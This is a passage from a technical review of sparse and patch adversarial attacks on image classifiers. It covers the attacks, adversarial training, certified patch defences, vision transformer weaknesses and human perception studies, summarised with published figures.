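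No cleverer combination of features avoids this. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem concerns an L-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η and an L1 attacker with a limit of 2. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer. A short argument explains why:

1. Take an input from class +1 and let the L-infinity attacker lower every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look exactly like those of class −1, while the strong feature still looks like that of class +1.
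2. Take an input from class −1 and let the L1 attacker reverse the sign of the strong feature, which uses the full budget of 2. The strong feature now looks like that of class +1, and the weak features still look like those of class −1.
3. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution, but their true classes differ. If a classifier answers −1 for 30% of such inputs, it is wrong on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. Whatever the share, the two error rates add up to 100%.
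4. The same holds with the classes swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, and their average is at least 50%.

The theorem assumes an L1 limit, but the L1 attacker in this argument changes only one feature, so the result also holds for an attacker with an L0 budget of one who can change that feature by 2. It adds to the earlier observation that a classifier resists sparse changes best by relying evenly on all values and resists L-infinity changes best by relying on very few.

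Real networks don't follow the model closely. In the model, training against L-infinity noise makes the classifier rely on the strong feature, which should make it easier to fool with sparse changes. In practice, this training made no difference on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it doubled the number of values an attacker had to change. Photographs probably contain many features between the two extremes that partly resist both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like the model's are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice.

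### Why L1 training helps more

L1 attacks are mathematically closer to sparse attacks. Averaging changes that alter at most k values, each by no more than 1, produces exactly the changes that have L1 size at most k and move no value by more than 1. An average of several changes never does more damage to a linear classifier than the worst of them. If we ignore limits on pixel brightness, a linear classifier therefore resists all the k-value changes exactly when it resists all the changes in this L1 set.

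Deep networks aren't linear, so the equivalence holds only roughly for them, but Zhong and Liu suggest it as one reason why L1 training helps. Their other reason is that L1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse changes, so L1 training uses images in which individual values have changed a lot. L2 training is an intermediate case, since a limit of 0.5 lets a single value change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows. At ten pixels, all four L2-trained networks did better than the L-infinity-trained ones.

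The usual L1 limit of 12 allows full-range changes to 12 channel values, or to four pixels if all three channels change fully. A sparse attack on 20 pixels can make a total change of up to 60. This may be why the L1-trained networks still classify about 45% of images correctly when ten pixels are attacked, but only 17% at 20. Some of the training attacks may also have been spread out, since Shirian and colleagues showed that an attacker can often succeed under an L1 limit without concentrating the change.

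### Training on sparse attacks

The most direct defence is to train on sparse attacks. The attack has to be fast and strong because it runs on every batch of training images. Random search is too slow for this. Zhong and Liu report that it gave trivial results with 20 steps per batch. They instead used 20 steps of Sparse-PGD, choosing one of its two versions at random for each batch.

Plain adversarial training with this attack gave a network with 36.2% robust accuracy at 20 pixels. Combining it with TRADES, a method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, raised this to 61.7% and made training more stable. The TRADES network's clean accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for the undefended network.

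Much of the improvement comes from training on larger attacks than the ones used in the test:

| Pixels changed in training | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% |
| 40 | 39.7% |
| 80 | 54.5% |
| 120 | 61.7% |
| 160 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 55.5% |

Even the network trained against 20-pixel attacks has twice the robust accuracy of the L1-trained ones. But L1 training and the best sparse training differ in both the kind of attack and the size of the training budget, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the kind of attack alone.

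The method also works on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the attacker could change 200 of 50,176 pixels, plain sparse training raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 61.2%. On German traffic signs, where the attacker could change 600 pixels, it rose from 0.3% to 85.4%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 86.2% after sparse training and 83.0% without it, but the tests used only 500 images, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

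Shamir and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training cannot remove sparse adversarial examples. Under their theory, changing about 101 channel values should be enough to reach any chosen class when there are 100 classes. In these results, an attacker with 200 pixels can change up to 600 values and needs only some wrong label, yet every attack failed on 61.2% of images. This doesn't formally refute the conjecture, which allows channel values outside the valid range. But unless the attacks missed a great many solutions, training can raise the number of changes needed to fool the classifier on valid images well above what the theory suggests.

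These networks are hard to attack with gradients. Against the TRADES network, the better version of Sparse-PGD leaves 81.7% of images correctly classified, while random search leaves 61.8%. The network has learned to resist the attack it was trained on much better than sparse changes in general. The 61.7% figure therefore depends almost entirely on random search, which Zhong and Liu note was still improving after 10,000 iterations, so the real robust accuracy could be a good deal lower.

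### What weaker attacks missed

Earlier claims of sparse robustness had the same problem. Zhong and Liu retrained networks with PGD0, an older sparse attack that takes gradient steps and keeps the largest changes. The TRADES version had 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD0, almost the same as the best figure above, but only 4.5% under the three attacks together, no better than networks trained against L-infinity noise.

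The next table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that can change up to 20 pixels. The last two networks were trained with TRADES. The Sparse-PGD row shows the result from the stronger of that attack's two versions.

| Attack | L-infinity-trained | L1-trained | Trained on PGD0 | Trained on Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 52.6% | 65.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
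| SAIF | 40.4% | 55.6% | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| PGD0 | 25.2% | 39.8% | 61.1% | 86.1% |
| CornerSearch (1,000 images) | 26.7% | 32.3% | 24.1% | 69.9% |
| Sparse-PGD | 9.0% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 81.7% |
| Random search | 6.1% | 25.0% | 4.9% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-PGD and random search | 5.3% | 16.9% | 4.5% | 61.7% |

Under SparseFool alone, the L-infinity-trained network appears to resist sparse changes on more than half of all images, ten times the figure under the combined attack. The comparison puts SparseFool at a disadvantage because it has no fixed pixel budget. Zhong and Liu had to cut its changes down to 20 pixels, which makes many of them fail. PGD0 and SAIF don't have this disadvantage, but they also overstate the network's robustness, by 20 to 35 percentage points.

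Sparse-PGD does better on the L1-trained network, and random search does better on the other three. The difference is largest on the networks trained with sparse attacks, where following the gradient is least reliable.

A test of the parts of Sparse-PGD shows that older methods are limited by how they revise their choice of pixels. On the other L1-trained network, PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% of images correctly classified. Keeping a continuous score for each pixel, instead of updating the choice of pixels directly, reduced this to 33.9%. Drawing new random scores when the choice stopped changing reduced it to 18.1%. The network was the same throughout, so the entire 31-point drop came from the attacker's ability to revise its choice of pixels.

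### From sparse to dense, and both at once

Training against sparse attacks may also increase resistance to dense ones. Zhong and Liu tested their sparse-trained networks only against sparse attacks, so the closest evidence comes from training against L1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an L1 limit of about 7.8 and an L-infinity limit of 4/255, which is half the usual L-infinity value. Their L1-trained network had 53.4% accuracy under L-infinity attack, compared with 71.0% for a network trained on that attack and 0.0% for an undefended one.

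So L1 training gave most of the benefit of L-infinity training, but the reverse was not true. When the attacker could choose either norm for each image, accuracy was 16.4% for the L-infinity-trained network and 53.1% for the L1-trained network.

Overlap between the two sets of changes can't explain this asymmetry. An L1 change of 7.8 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 0.65/255, far less than the L-infinity attacker's 4/255. The L1-trained network therefore resists dense changes much larger than any used in its training. Perhaps L1 training reduces the network's sensitivity across the whole image, while L-infinity training relies more on the cap on each change. The experiment doesn't test this.

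The result was the opposite on MNIST. An L2-trained network had 0.4% accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and an L1-trained network had 0.0% when the attacker could choose between L-infinity, L1 and L2. The 0.3 limit is almost a third of the brightness range and nearly 20 times the limit on CIFAR-10, so the results may differ as much because of the size of the allowed changes as because of the images.

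Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on several norms at once. In the more successful version, they attacked each training image under every norm and trained on whichever attack did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, this gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker free to choose between L1 and L-infinity. The two specialised networks had 66.2% and 71.0% against their own attacks, so a single network with no trade-off could have reached 66.2%. Covering both norms therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Average accuracy over the two attacks was 64.1%, only slightly above the 61.1% when the attacker could choose, so most images were robust to both attacks or to neither.

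Mixing the two kinds of change in one image lowered accuracy only slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This is close to the prediction for a linear classifier, for which such mixtures are no stronger than the better of the two attacks. The network also classified all its attacked training images correctly but did far worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that it may have memorised the training images because training did not produce features robust to both attacks.

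On MNIST, training on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together gave only 52% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among them. The network again learned thresholds that masked its gradients, which made the L1 and L2 attacks used in training ineffective. Training therefore appeared to succeed, although the network had not become robust. These 2019 experiments measured L1 robustness, so they don't show how well a network trained on both L-infinity and truly sparse attacks would do against an attacker who changes 20 pixels.

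### L1 attacks that spread out after training

A more recent result seems at first to contradict the weak transfer. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026), Duhme, Eilers and Jiang found that successful L1-type attacks altered a much larger share of the image after adversarial training, and almost all of it for some transformers. They conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

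The study covered nine architectures on four datasets. Adversarial training used a norm drawn at random from those between L1 and L2 for each attacked image. The researchers then attacked the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks with a budget just large enough to reduce accuracy to a third of its clean value, and counted the pixels that changed by any amount.

Their training did not include L-infinity attacks, so the result doesn't conflict with the low figures for L-infinity-trained networks. It agrees with the finding that L1 and L2 training give more protection against sparse changes. But the number of pixels an L1 attack alters is a poor measure of that protection. Reducing a more robust network's accuracy to a third takes a larger L1 budget, and because each value can change only by a limited amount, using up that budget requires changing more values. An L1 attack also doesn't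 minimize the number of values it changes, so it may alter thousands when a few dozen would be enough. Duhme and colleagues found that the count depended on which of two algorithms they used, even though the norms were almost identical. They did not run an attack with an L0 limit.

Cinà and colleagues ran both σ-zero and the L1-type attack EAD on the same CIFAR-10 networks, so their measurements allow a direct check of the count.

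| Training | EAD, median values changed | σ-zero, median values changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 5 |
| L-infinity (first network above) | 90 | 11 |
| L2 | 360 | 15 |
| L1 (first network above) | 800 | 32 |
| L1 (second network above) | 768 | 20 |

As in the 2026 study, the L1-type attack, EAD, spreads its changes over more values after L1 or L2 training, and on the L1-trained networks it alters about a quarter of all values. The σ-zero attack, which looks for sparse changes, can fool the same networks by altering about 1% of the values or fewer. Both attacks change more values after L1 training than on the undefended network, so Duhme and colleagues' conclusion has the right direction for networks trained that way. After L-infinity training, EAD changes fewer values than it does on the undefended network, while σ-zero has to change twice as many.

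## One contiguous patch or many scattered pixels

The attacks described so far could change pixels anywhere in the picture. An adversarial patch changes only the pixels in one block, usually a small square, and may give each of them any colour. A square patch of side r changes at most r² pixels, so an L0 attack with a budget of r² pixels could make the same change. The best scattered attack is therefore at least as strong as the best patch with the same pixel budget. Any gap between them is what an attacker gains by combining pixels from different parts of the picture.

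An attacker limited to one patch has far fewer choices of pixels than one who can scatter them. A 20 × 20 patch fits into a 224 × 224 picture in 205 × 205 = 42,025 places. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 scattered pixels, and more than 10¹⁰¹⁰ ways to choose 400, the number in the patch.

### Fifty scattered pixels against a block of 400

Croce and colleagues also attacked their VGG and ResNet-50 networks with 20 × 20 patches, which cover 0.8% of an ImageNet image. Their random search either moves the patch a short distance or recolours part of it, and keeps the change if it lowers the correct class's lead. They compared it with LOAP, a 2020 attack by Rao, Stutz and Schiele that uses the network's gradients to choose the colours.

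| Attack | Pixels changed | What the attacker uses | Measure | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, random search | 50 | output scores | robust error | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| Patch, random search | 400 | output scores | success rate | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Patch, LOAP | 400 | true gradients | success rate | 98.3% | 82.2% |

The scattered attack was measured differently, but its success rate was at least 97% on the VGG and 94% on the ResNet-50. Fifty scattered pixels therefore do about as much damage to the VGG as the best of these patches, which has eight times as many pixels, and clearly more damage to the ResNet-50. A better patch attack could narrow the gap on the ResNet-50.

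Random search beat gradient-based attacks on scattered pixels but lost to them on patches. The gap was larger when the attacker had to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen class using a 40 × 40 patch. In that test, the gradient-based attack LOAP succeeded on 99.4% of pictures for the VGG and 94.8% for the ResNet-50, compared with 72.7% and 55.6% for random search.

Methods designed for dense attacks work well on a patch once its location is fixed, probably because the attack is then a dense attack on a very small image, the patch itself. The attacker can change every value inside the patch, and any weighted average of two permitted patches is also permitted. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Give Me Your Attention* that restricting a patch's colour values to between 0 and 1 is equivalent to an L-infinity limit of 0.5 around mid-grey.

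A test by Zhong and Liu fits this explanation. They let an attacker recolour one full row of pixels in pictures from their 100-class version of ImageNet. The attacker has only 224 rows to choose from, so nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the colours. Random search reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 54.8%, while their gradient-based attack reduced it to 5.2%.

An adversarial frame changes only a border around the picture, so the attacker can't choose where to place it. A border two pixels wide on a 224 × 224 picture contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the total. Croce and colleagues report very high success rates for such frames. Since the border usually leaves most of the object uncovered, the attack must work mainly by adding misleading signals rather than by hiding the object.

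### What a patch offers in return

Scattered-pixel attacks are hard to carry out in the physical world. A printed version would work only if the camera mapped each dot onto one particular pixel, whereas a printed patch stays in one piece when the camera moves. An attacker can also design a patch that works in many pictures.

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced such patches in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). Using networks they had full access to, they designed a patch to fool a classifier in any position on any picture. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg optimised a patch directly against the target network on a set of training pictures, then tested it on new ones.

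Croce and colleagues made reusable patches using only the network's output scores. Each patch was 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the picture, and had to make the network assign any picture to a chosen class. They scored each candidate patch on 30 pictures, placing it at random in each, and drew new pictures and positions every 10,000 queries. The best version succeeded on 72.9% of pictures for the VGG over ten target classes. Patches made for a single picture reached about the same rate with 1,600 pixels instead of 2,500, though with a different query budget.

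Reuse on another network was much harder. Patches that Croce and colleagues designed on a ResNet made the VGG predict the chosen class at most 3.3% of the time. Scattered changes can transfer more often when the task is easier. Zhong and Liu designed 20-pixel changes on a CIFAR-10 VGG-11, which fooled that network on 58.0% of pictures and a ResNet-18 on 43.9%. But any wrong label counted as a success and each change had to work on only one picture, so the two tests don't show which kind of attack transfers better between networks.

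### Counting blocks instead of pixels

Scattered pixels and patches are two ends of a range, which Zhong and Liu cover with a group L0 norm. This norm counts the fewest groups of pixels needed to contain all the changed pixels. The groups can be rows, columns, square windows or any other shape, and they may overlap. If each group is a single pixel, the norm is the ordinary L0 pixel count. If the groups are all the 5 × 5 windows, a limit of one allows changes within one 5 × 5 patch.

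If changes are counted in 3 × 3 windows, two changed pixels side by side count as one window, while two in opposite corners of the picture count as two. A CIFAR-10 picture has 900 such windows. An attacker allowed two of them can change up to 18 pixels but has only 404,550 pairs of windows to choose from, whereas 18 scattered pixels can be chosen in about 2 × 10³⁸ ways.

Finding the smallest number of overlapping windows is hard in general, so the attack instead counts the windows it has selected. It chooses windows by score, as the scattered version chooses pixels. With fewer than five 3 × 3 windows, the true minimum was more than 95% of the number selected, so counting this way wastes little of the budget.

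Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a different count to favour blocks. They penalise a smooth approximation of the number of overlapping windows that contain any change. With 3 × 3 windows at every position, nine pixels far apart touch 81 windows, because each pixel lies in nine, while nine pixels in a solid square touch only 25. They note that without such a rule, pixel-wise attacks usually produce scattered changes that form no coherent region.

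### Whether training on scattered pixels stops patches

Zhong and Liu took networks trained on scattered-pixel attacks and tested them against attacks on rows and patches. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same kind of block, row or patch, used in the test. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy under any attack.

| Dataset | Attacker's budget | Most pixels changed | Undefended | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the tested kind of block |
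|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | one 14 × 14 patch | 196 | unclear | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |

(For the undefended network and the 14 × 14 patch, Zhong and Liu list 1.7%. A test on 500 pictures can't give that figure, because each picture counts for 0.2 points. The CIFAR-10 entry is identical, so this may be a copying error.)

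Training on scattered pixels helps against patches on CIFAR-10 and against rows on ImageNet, but hardly at all against patches on ImageNet. Training on the same kind of block that the attack uses helps more in every case.

The patch results also lower the estimates of robustness to scattered pixels. Judging by their names and clean accuracy, these appear to be the same two networks that had robust accuracies of 61.7% against 20 scattered pixels on CIFAR-10 and 61.2% against 200 on ImageNet. Two 3 × 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, and two 10 × 10 patches at most 200, so both attacks fit within the scattered-pixel budgets. Robust accuracy at those budgets is therefore at most 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.0% on ImageNet. For about half of all the ImageNet pictures, the scattered attacks failed even though a successful change existed within the budget.

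Zhong and Liu take the low patch figures as a sign that trained networks don't resist kinds of change they weren't trained on. Yet the training budgets, 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet, were large enough to allow these patches. The training attack presumably rarely produced any, since a search that exchanges a few pixels at a time may have trouble assembling a block that works only when many neighbouring pixels have the right colours. Adding a patch attack to every test of robustness to scattered pixel changes would be an easy precaution.

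The correction also weakens the evidence against Shamir and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial training cannot remove sparse adversarial examples. By changing 200 pixels, an attacker can fool the adversarially trained ImageNet network on at least nine in ten pictures. The figure before the correction was about four in ten.

Zhong and Liu don't test the patch-trained networks against scattered pixels, but their patch results still limit how accurate those networks could be. The network trained on pairs of 10 × 10 patches can classify at most 35.8% of pictures correctly when the attacker may change any 200 pixels, because the attacker could choose pixels that form two such patches. How far below 35.8% its accuracy would fall is unknown.

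A block can also work without extreme colours. Zhong and Liu limited each channel value to a change of 8/255, the usual limit for dense attacks, and attacked an undefended ImageNet network with 83.0% clean accuracy. A circle of 208 pixels reduced its accuracy to 44.2%, and a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced it to 2.0%. The letter covers only 3.5% of the picture, so changing every pixel by 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs to fool this network. This supports the earlier doubt about judging an undefended network's weakness to sparse attacks by comparison with dense attacks at 8/255.

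### How convolution and attention handle a local change

The first layer of a convolutional network combines only neighbouring pixels, so a patch affects less of that layer's output than the same number of scattered pixels can. With 3 × 3 filters, a 16 × 16 patch influences 18 × 18 = 324 output positions, while 256 pixels scattered far apart can influence 256 × 9 = 2,304.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a patch attack to show that vision transformers are not necessarily more robust than convolutional networks. The paper describes an earlier conjecture that transformers are more robust because a local disturbance matters less to a network that relies on the whole picture.

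The weakness comes from how attention works. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each tile of the picture. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. With 196 tiles and equal similarities, each tile gets a weight of about 0.5%. But the weights grow exponentially with similarity, so a tile whose similarity is 5.3 higher than the others' gets half the weight, and one whose similarity is 9.9 higher gets 99%. A patch that moves its tile's key close to all the queries can therefore dominate what every other tile receives.

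Lovisotto and colleagues found that standard gradient attacks make little use of this route, because in trained transformers the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. They therefore designed their attack to also increase the similarity between the patch's key and the queries. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a 16 × 16 patch that exactly filled the tile in the top left corner. DeiT-B has the same design as ViT-B but was trained differently.

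| Network | Share of picture | Clean accuracy | Under random search | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.51% | 80.6% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 0.51% | 85.0% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 0.51% | 82.0% | 57.3% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, larger pictures | 0.17% | 86.4% | 65.9% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, larger pictures | 0.17% | 82.0% | 71.2% | 39.8% |

Placing the patch in the corner probably favours the convolutional network, and Lovisotto and colleagues say that a patch in the centre could harm it more. In the corner, the patch fooled the ResNet-50 on about 39% of the pictures it had classified correctly. When Croce and colleagues let LOAP place a somewhat larger patch anywhere, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 82%. That is still well below the near-total failure of ViT-B, so the transformer's greater weakness doesn't seem to be due only to the patch being in the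 corner.

ViT-B and DeiT-B share a design but aren't equally easy to fool, so the design isn't the whole explanation. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that the query and key weights amplify small changes more strongly after training. By their measure, amplification in the first layer was about 0.8 in an untrained network, 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B. Yet DeiT-B was harder to fool, so this measure alone doesn't predict how vulnerable a transformer is.

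Tests on DETR provide better evidence for the mechanism. DETR finds objects in pictures by passing the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch near the top left corner of 100 pictures, covering less than 0.64% of each, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. An attack aimed only at the attention weights of the first transformer layer cut one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, while a standard attack on the network's output cut it to 31.8. Other versions were less vulnerable to the attention-only attack, and one kept a score of 29.5.

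Attention can also protect a network. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with tiles damaged by natural corruption, because attention gives those tiles little weight, but cope worse with adversarial tiles. They propose a defence that rescales the similarities before the network turns them into weights. In the example with 196 tiles, halving all the similarities would reduce the patch's weight from 99% to about 42%.

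*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that patches for transformers must line up exactly with the network's tiles, and that Gu and colleagues saw success drop sharply after a shift of one pixel. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so small shifts should matter less. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object can't control the alignment, so the near-zero accuracies above are a poor guide to attacks through a camera. Those accuracies also don't show how transformers respond to scattered pixels, which would alter many tiles slightly instead of replacing one completely.

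### Why patches are easier to certify against

A patch certificate is a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the label, regardless of its position or contents. Such certificates exist for large networks on ImageNet and for patches of about a thousand pixels. For scattered pixels, Deng and colleagues could prove the equivalent only for small networks and changes to at most six pixels.

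The difference comes from masking. If a defender blanks out a region containing the whole patch, the attacker's pixels have no effect on the classifier's answer. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but a short list of masks can cover every possible position. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of masks needed. A mask of side M hides a patch of side p when the patch's centre falls within a smaller square of side M − p, so covering a picture of side L takes L/(M − p) masks in each direction, rounded up. A 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of an ImageNet picture, has 37,249 possible positions, and 14 × 14 = 196 masks of size 48 × 48 are enough to cover them all.

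No short list of masks can cover every set of scattered pixels. If each mask hid half the picture, the chance that it hid all of 50 randomly chosen pixels would be about one in 2⁵⁰, so covering every choice of 50 would take at least 2⁵⁰ masks, or about 10¹⁵.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, turns masking into a certified defence. It works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
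2. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If a minority answer survives all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one mask hides it, and the network answers correctly under that mask, with or without a second one. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct answer. The defender can therefore certify a picture by checking all pairs of masks on the clean version, without considering any attack.

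*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture, placed anywhere, with 83.9% clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues list the same figures for a vision transformer, and a certified accuracy of 53.0% for a ResNet. The transformer is therefore easier to certify than the ResNet, even though it is also easier to fool with a patch. Both facts fit Gu and colleagues' finding, since a blank mask resembles natural damage, which attention can ignore. For at least 62.1% of pictures, covering any two regions leaves enough evidence for the correct label. When a patch fools an undefended transformer on such a picture, it overrides evidence that is still there.

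Lyu and colleagues claim a certified accuracy of 75.5% for their own defence, which uses a single round of masks, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Their masks cover each possible patch position exactly k times. If the classifier's answers on the masked pictures disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority answer if there is no such class. An attacker who knows this rule could design a patch that lets the classifier label one extra masked picture correctly but makes it give the same wrong answer on the rest. The correct class would then appear k + 1 times, and the defence would return the wrong majority answer. Unless some further condition rules this out, PatchCleanser's figure is the safer one.

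The certificate depends on how well the network tolerates masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to images of German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% of images for a wide convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50, because the masks alone caused errors. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Against digital patches, the retrained networks with the defence classified 80.9% and 85.7% of images correctly, but those patches targeted the undefended networks. An attacker who targeted the defence itself could push accuracy lower, though not below the certified figures. Each image required 666 classifications, 36 with single masks and 630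 with pairs of masks.

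## Whether people notice a few changed pixels

An ordinary adversarial patch is easy to see. Scattered changes are often visible too, because the attacker can give each pixel any colour. Papers on adversarial examples nevertheless tend to call the changes imperceptible, a word that can stand for three different claims:

- **Invisible:** a person who compares the altered picture with the original can't tell them apart.
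- **Inconspicuous:** a person can see the change but takes it for dirt, noise or decoration.
- **Label-preserving:** a person still names the same object.

An invisible change is also inconspicuous and label-preserving, but a visible change can have either property too. For example, a black dot in a blue sky is easy to see, but the picture still clearly shows a sky.

### Whether people still name the right object

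*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced JSMA, an early sparse attack. On MNIST, JSMA made the classifier output a chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The paper claims that people cannot perceive these changes, but its experiment tested whether people could still recognize the digits. The 349 participants said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed (112 pixels), and 71% of those with more. People could therefore usually still identify the original digit, but they may have noticed the changes.

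Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether an image always keeps its label when the change to it has a small norm. They recruited 399 people in the United States and gave each 25 images to sort into ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. Nobody saw two versions of the same image.

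For the L0 test, 201 people looked at MNIST digits. JSMA changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, about 38. For the third group, a member of the research team edited the digits by hand and changed 4.5% of the pixels, about 35. The L2 and L-infinity tests each used CIFAR-10 images and 99 people. In these two tests, an algorithm made the third group's images by lowering their structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) to the originals. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

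| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 row shows that changing 35 pixels can make nearly everyone see a different digit, if the pixels are chosen for that purpose. People were also about as confident in their answers on those images as on the unaltered ones. The table doesn't show that sparse changes are more likely than dense ones to alter the label people give, because the tests differ in dataset, method and how large a change they allowed. For example, an L-infinity change of 0.1 is more than three times the customary 8/255.

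That matters for the larger MNIST budgets. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared real digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s, and the closest pair by L0 was a 3 and a 7 that differed in 63 pixels. The hand edits changed the label with little more than half as many, so a budget below 63 doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. The concentration bound of 85 pixels is well above both figures and leaves room to redraw a digit. The attacks that change 7 to 13 pixels are less likely to change which digit people see. Sharif and colleagues note that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people, but they didn't test one.

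### When people notice a change

Asking people to name the object in a picture is a crude test of whether they can see a change, since they notice a change long before it is strong enough to alter what they think the picture shows. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured directly when people notice. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels on each side, and pressed a key to strengthen a change one brightness step at a time. They stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. The researchers hid some obvious changes among the trials and kept only the 42 of 68 participants who responded to all of these changes at the right moment.

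The table gives the median strength at which people noticed a change, in steps of 1/255. Each change moved all the chosen values by the same amount towards the far end of the brightness range.

| Photograph | What changed | Channel values | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All channels of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Cat | Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
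| Cat | Red channel of 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | All channels of a central 8 × 12 block | 288 | 35 |
| Panda | All channels of a central 101 × 101 square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The first five rows have the same L0 count, but the strength needed varies by a factor of two. Placement and colour must therefore matter as well as the number and size of the changes, and no norm accounts for them. Sen and colleagues conclude that people don't judge by any pixel norm, though an L3 norm came closest of the measures they tried.

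Many participants did not notice a change to a single red channel value, even when it was 128 steps, half the brightness range. The strongest attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks change a median of between 5 and 24 values, more than the one that many people missed but fewer than the 288 that they noticed at moderate strength. Those attacks can move a value across the whole range, so some of their changes are probably visible and others are not. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing people the output of a minimal L0 attack beside the original image.

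Dense changes were easier to see than their reputation suggests. When the change followed the direction of a one-step gradient attack, people noticed it on the panda photograph at a median total change (L1 size) equal to about 4/255 per value. The customary dense limits of 4/255 and 8/255 are therefore at or above the point where an attentive viewer sees something, at least on that photograph. People are still far more sensitive to sparse attacks, since they noticed the 96 scattered pixels at less than a hundredth of the total change that the dense attack needed.

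These thresholds probably overstate how observant people would be in practice. Participants knew that a change was coming, watched it grow and could go back to the original. An inspector who sees only the altered picture has none of these advantages.

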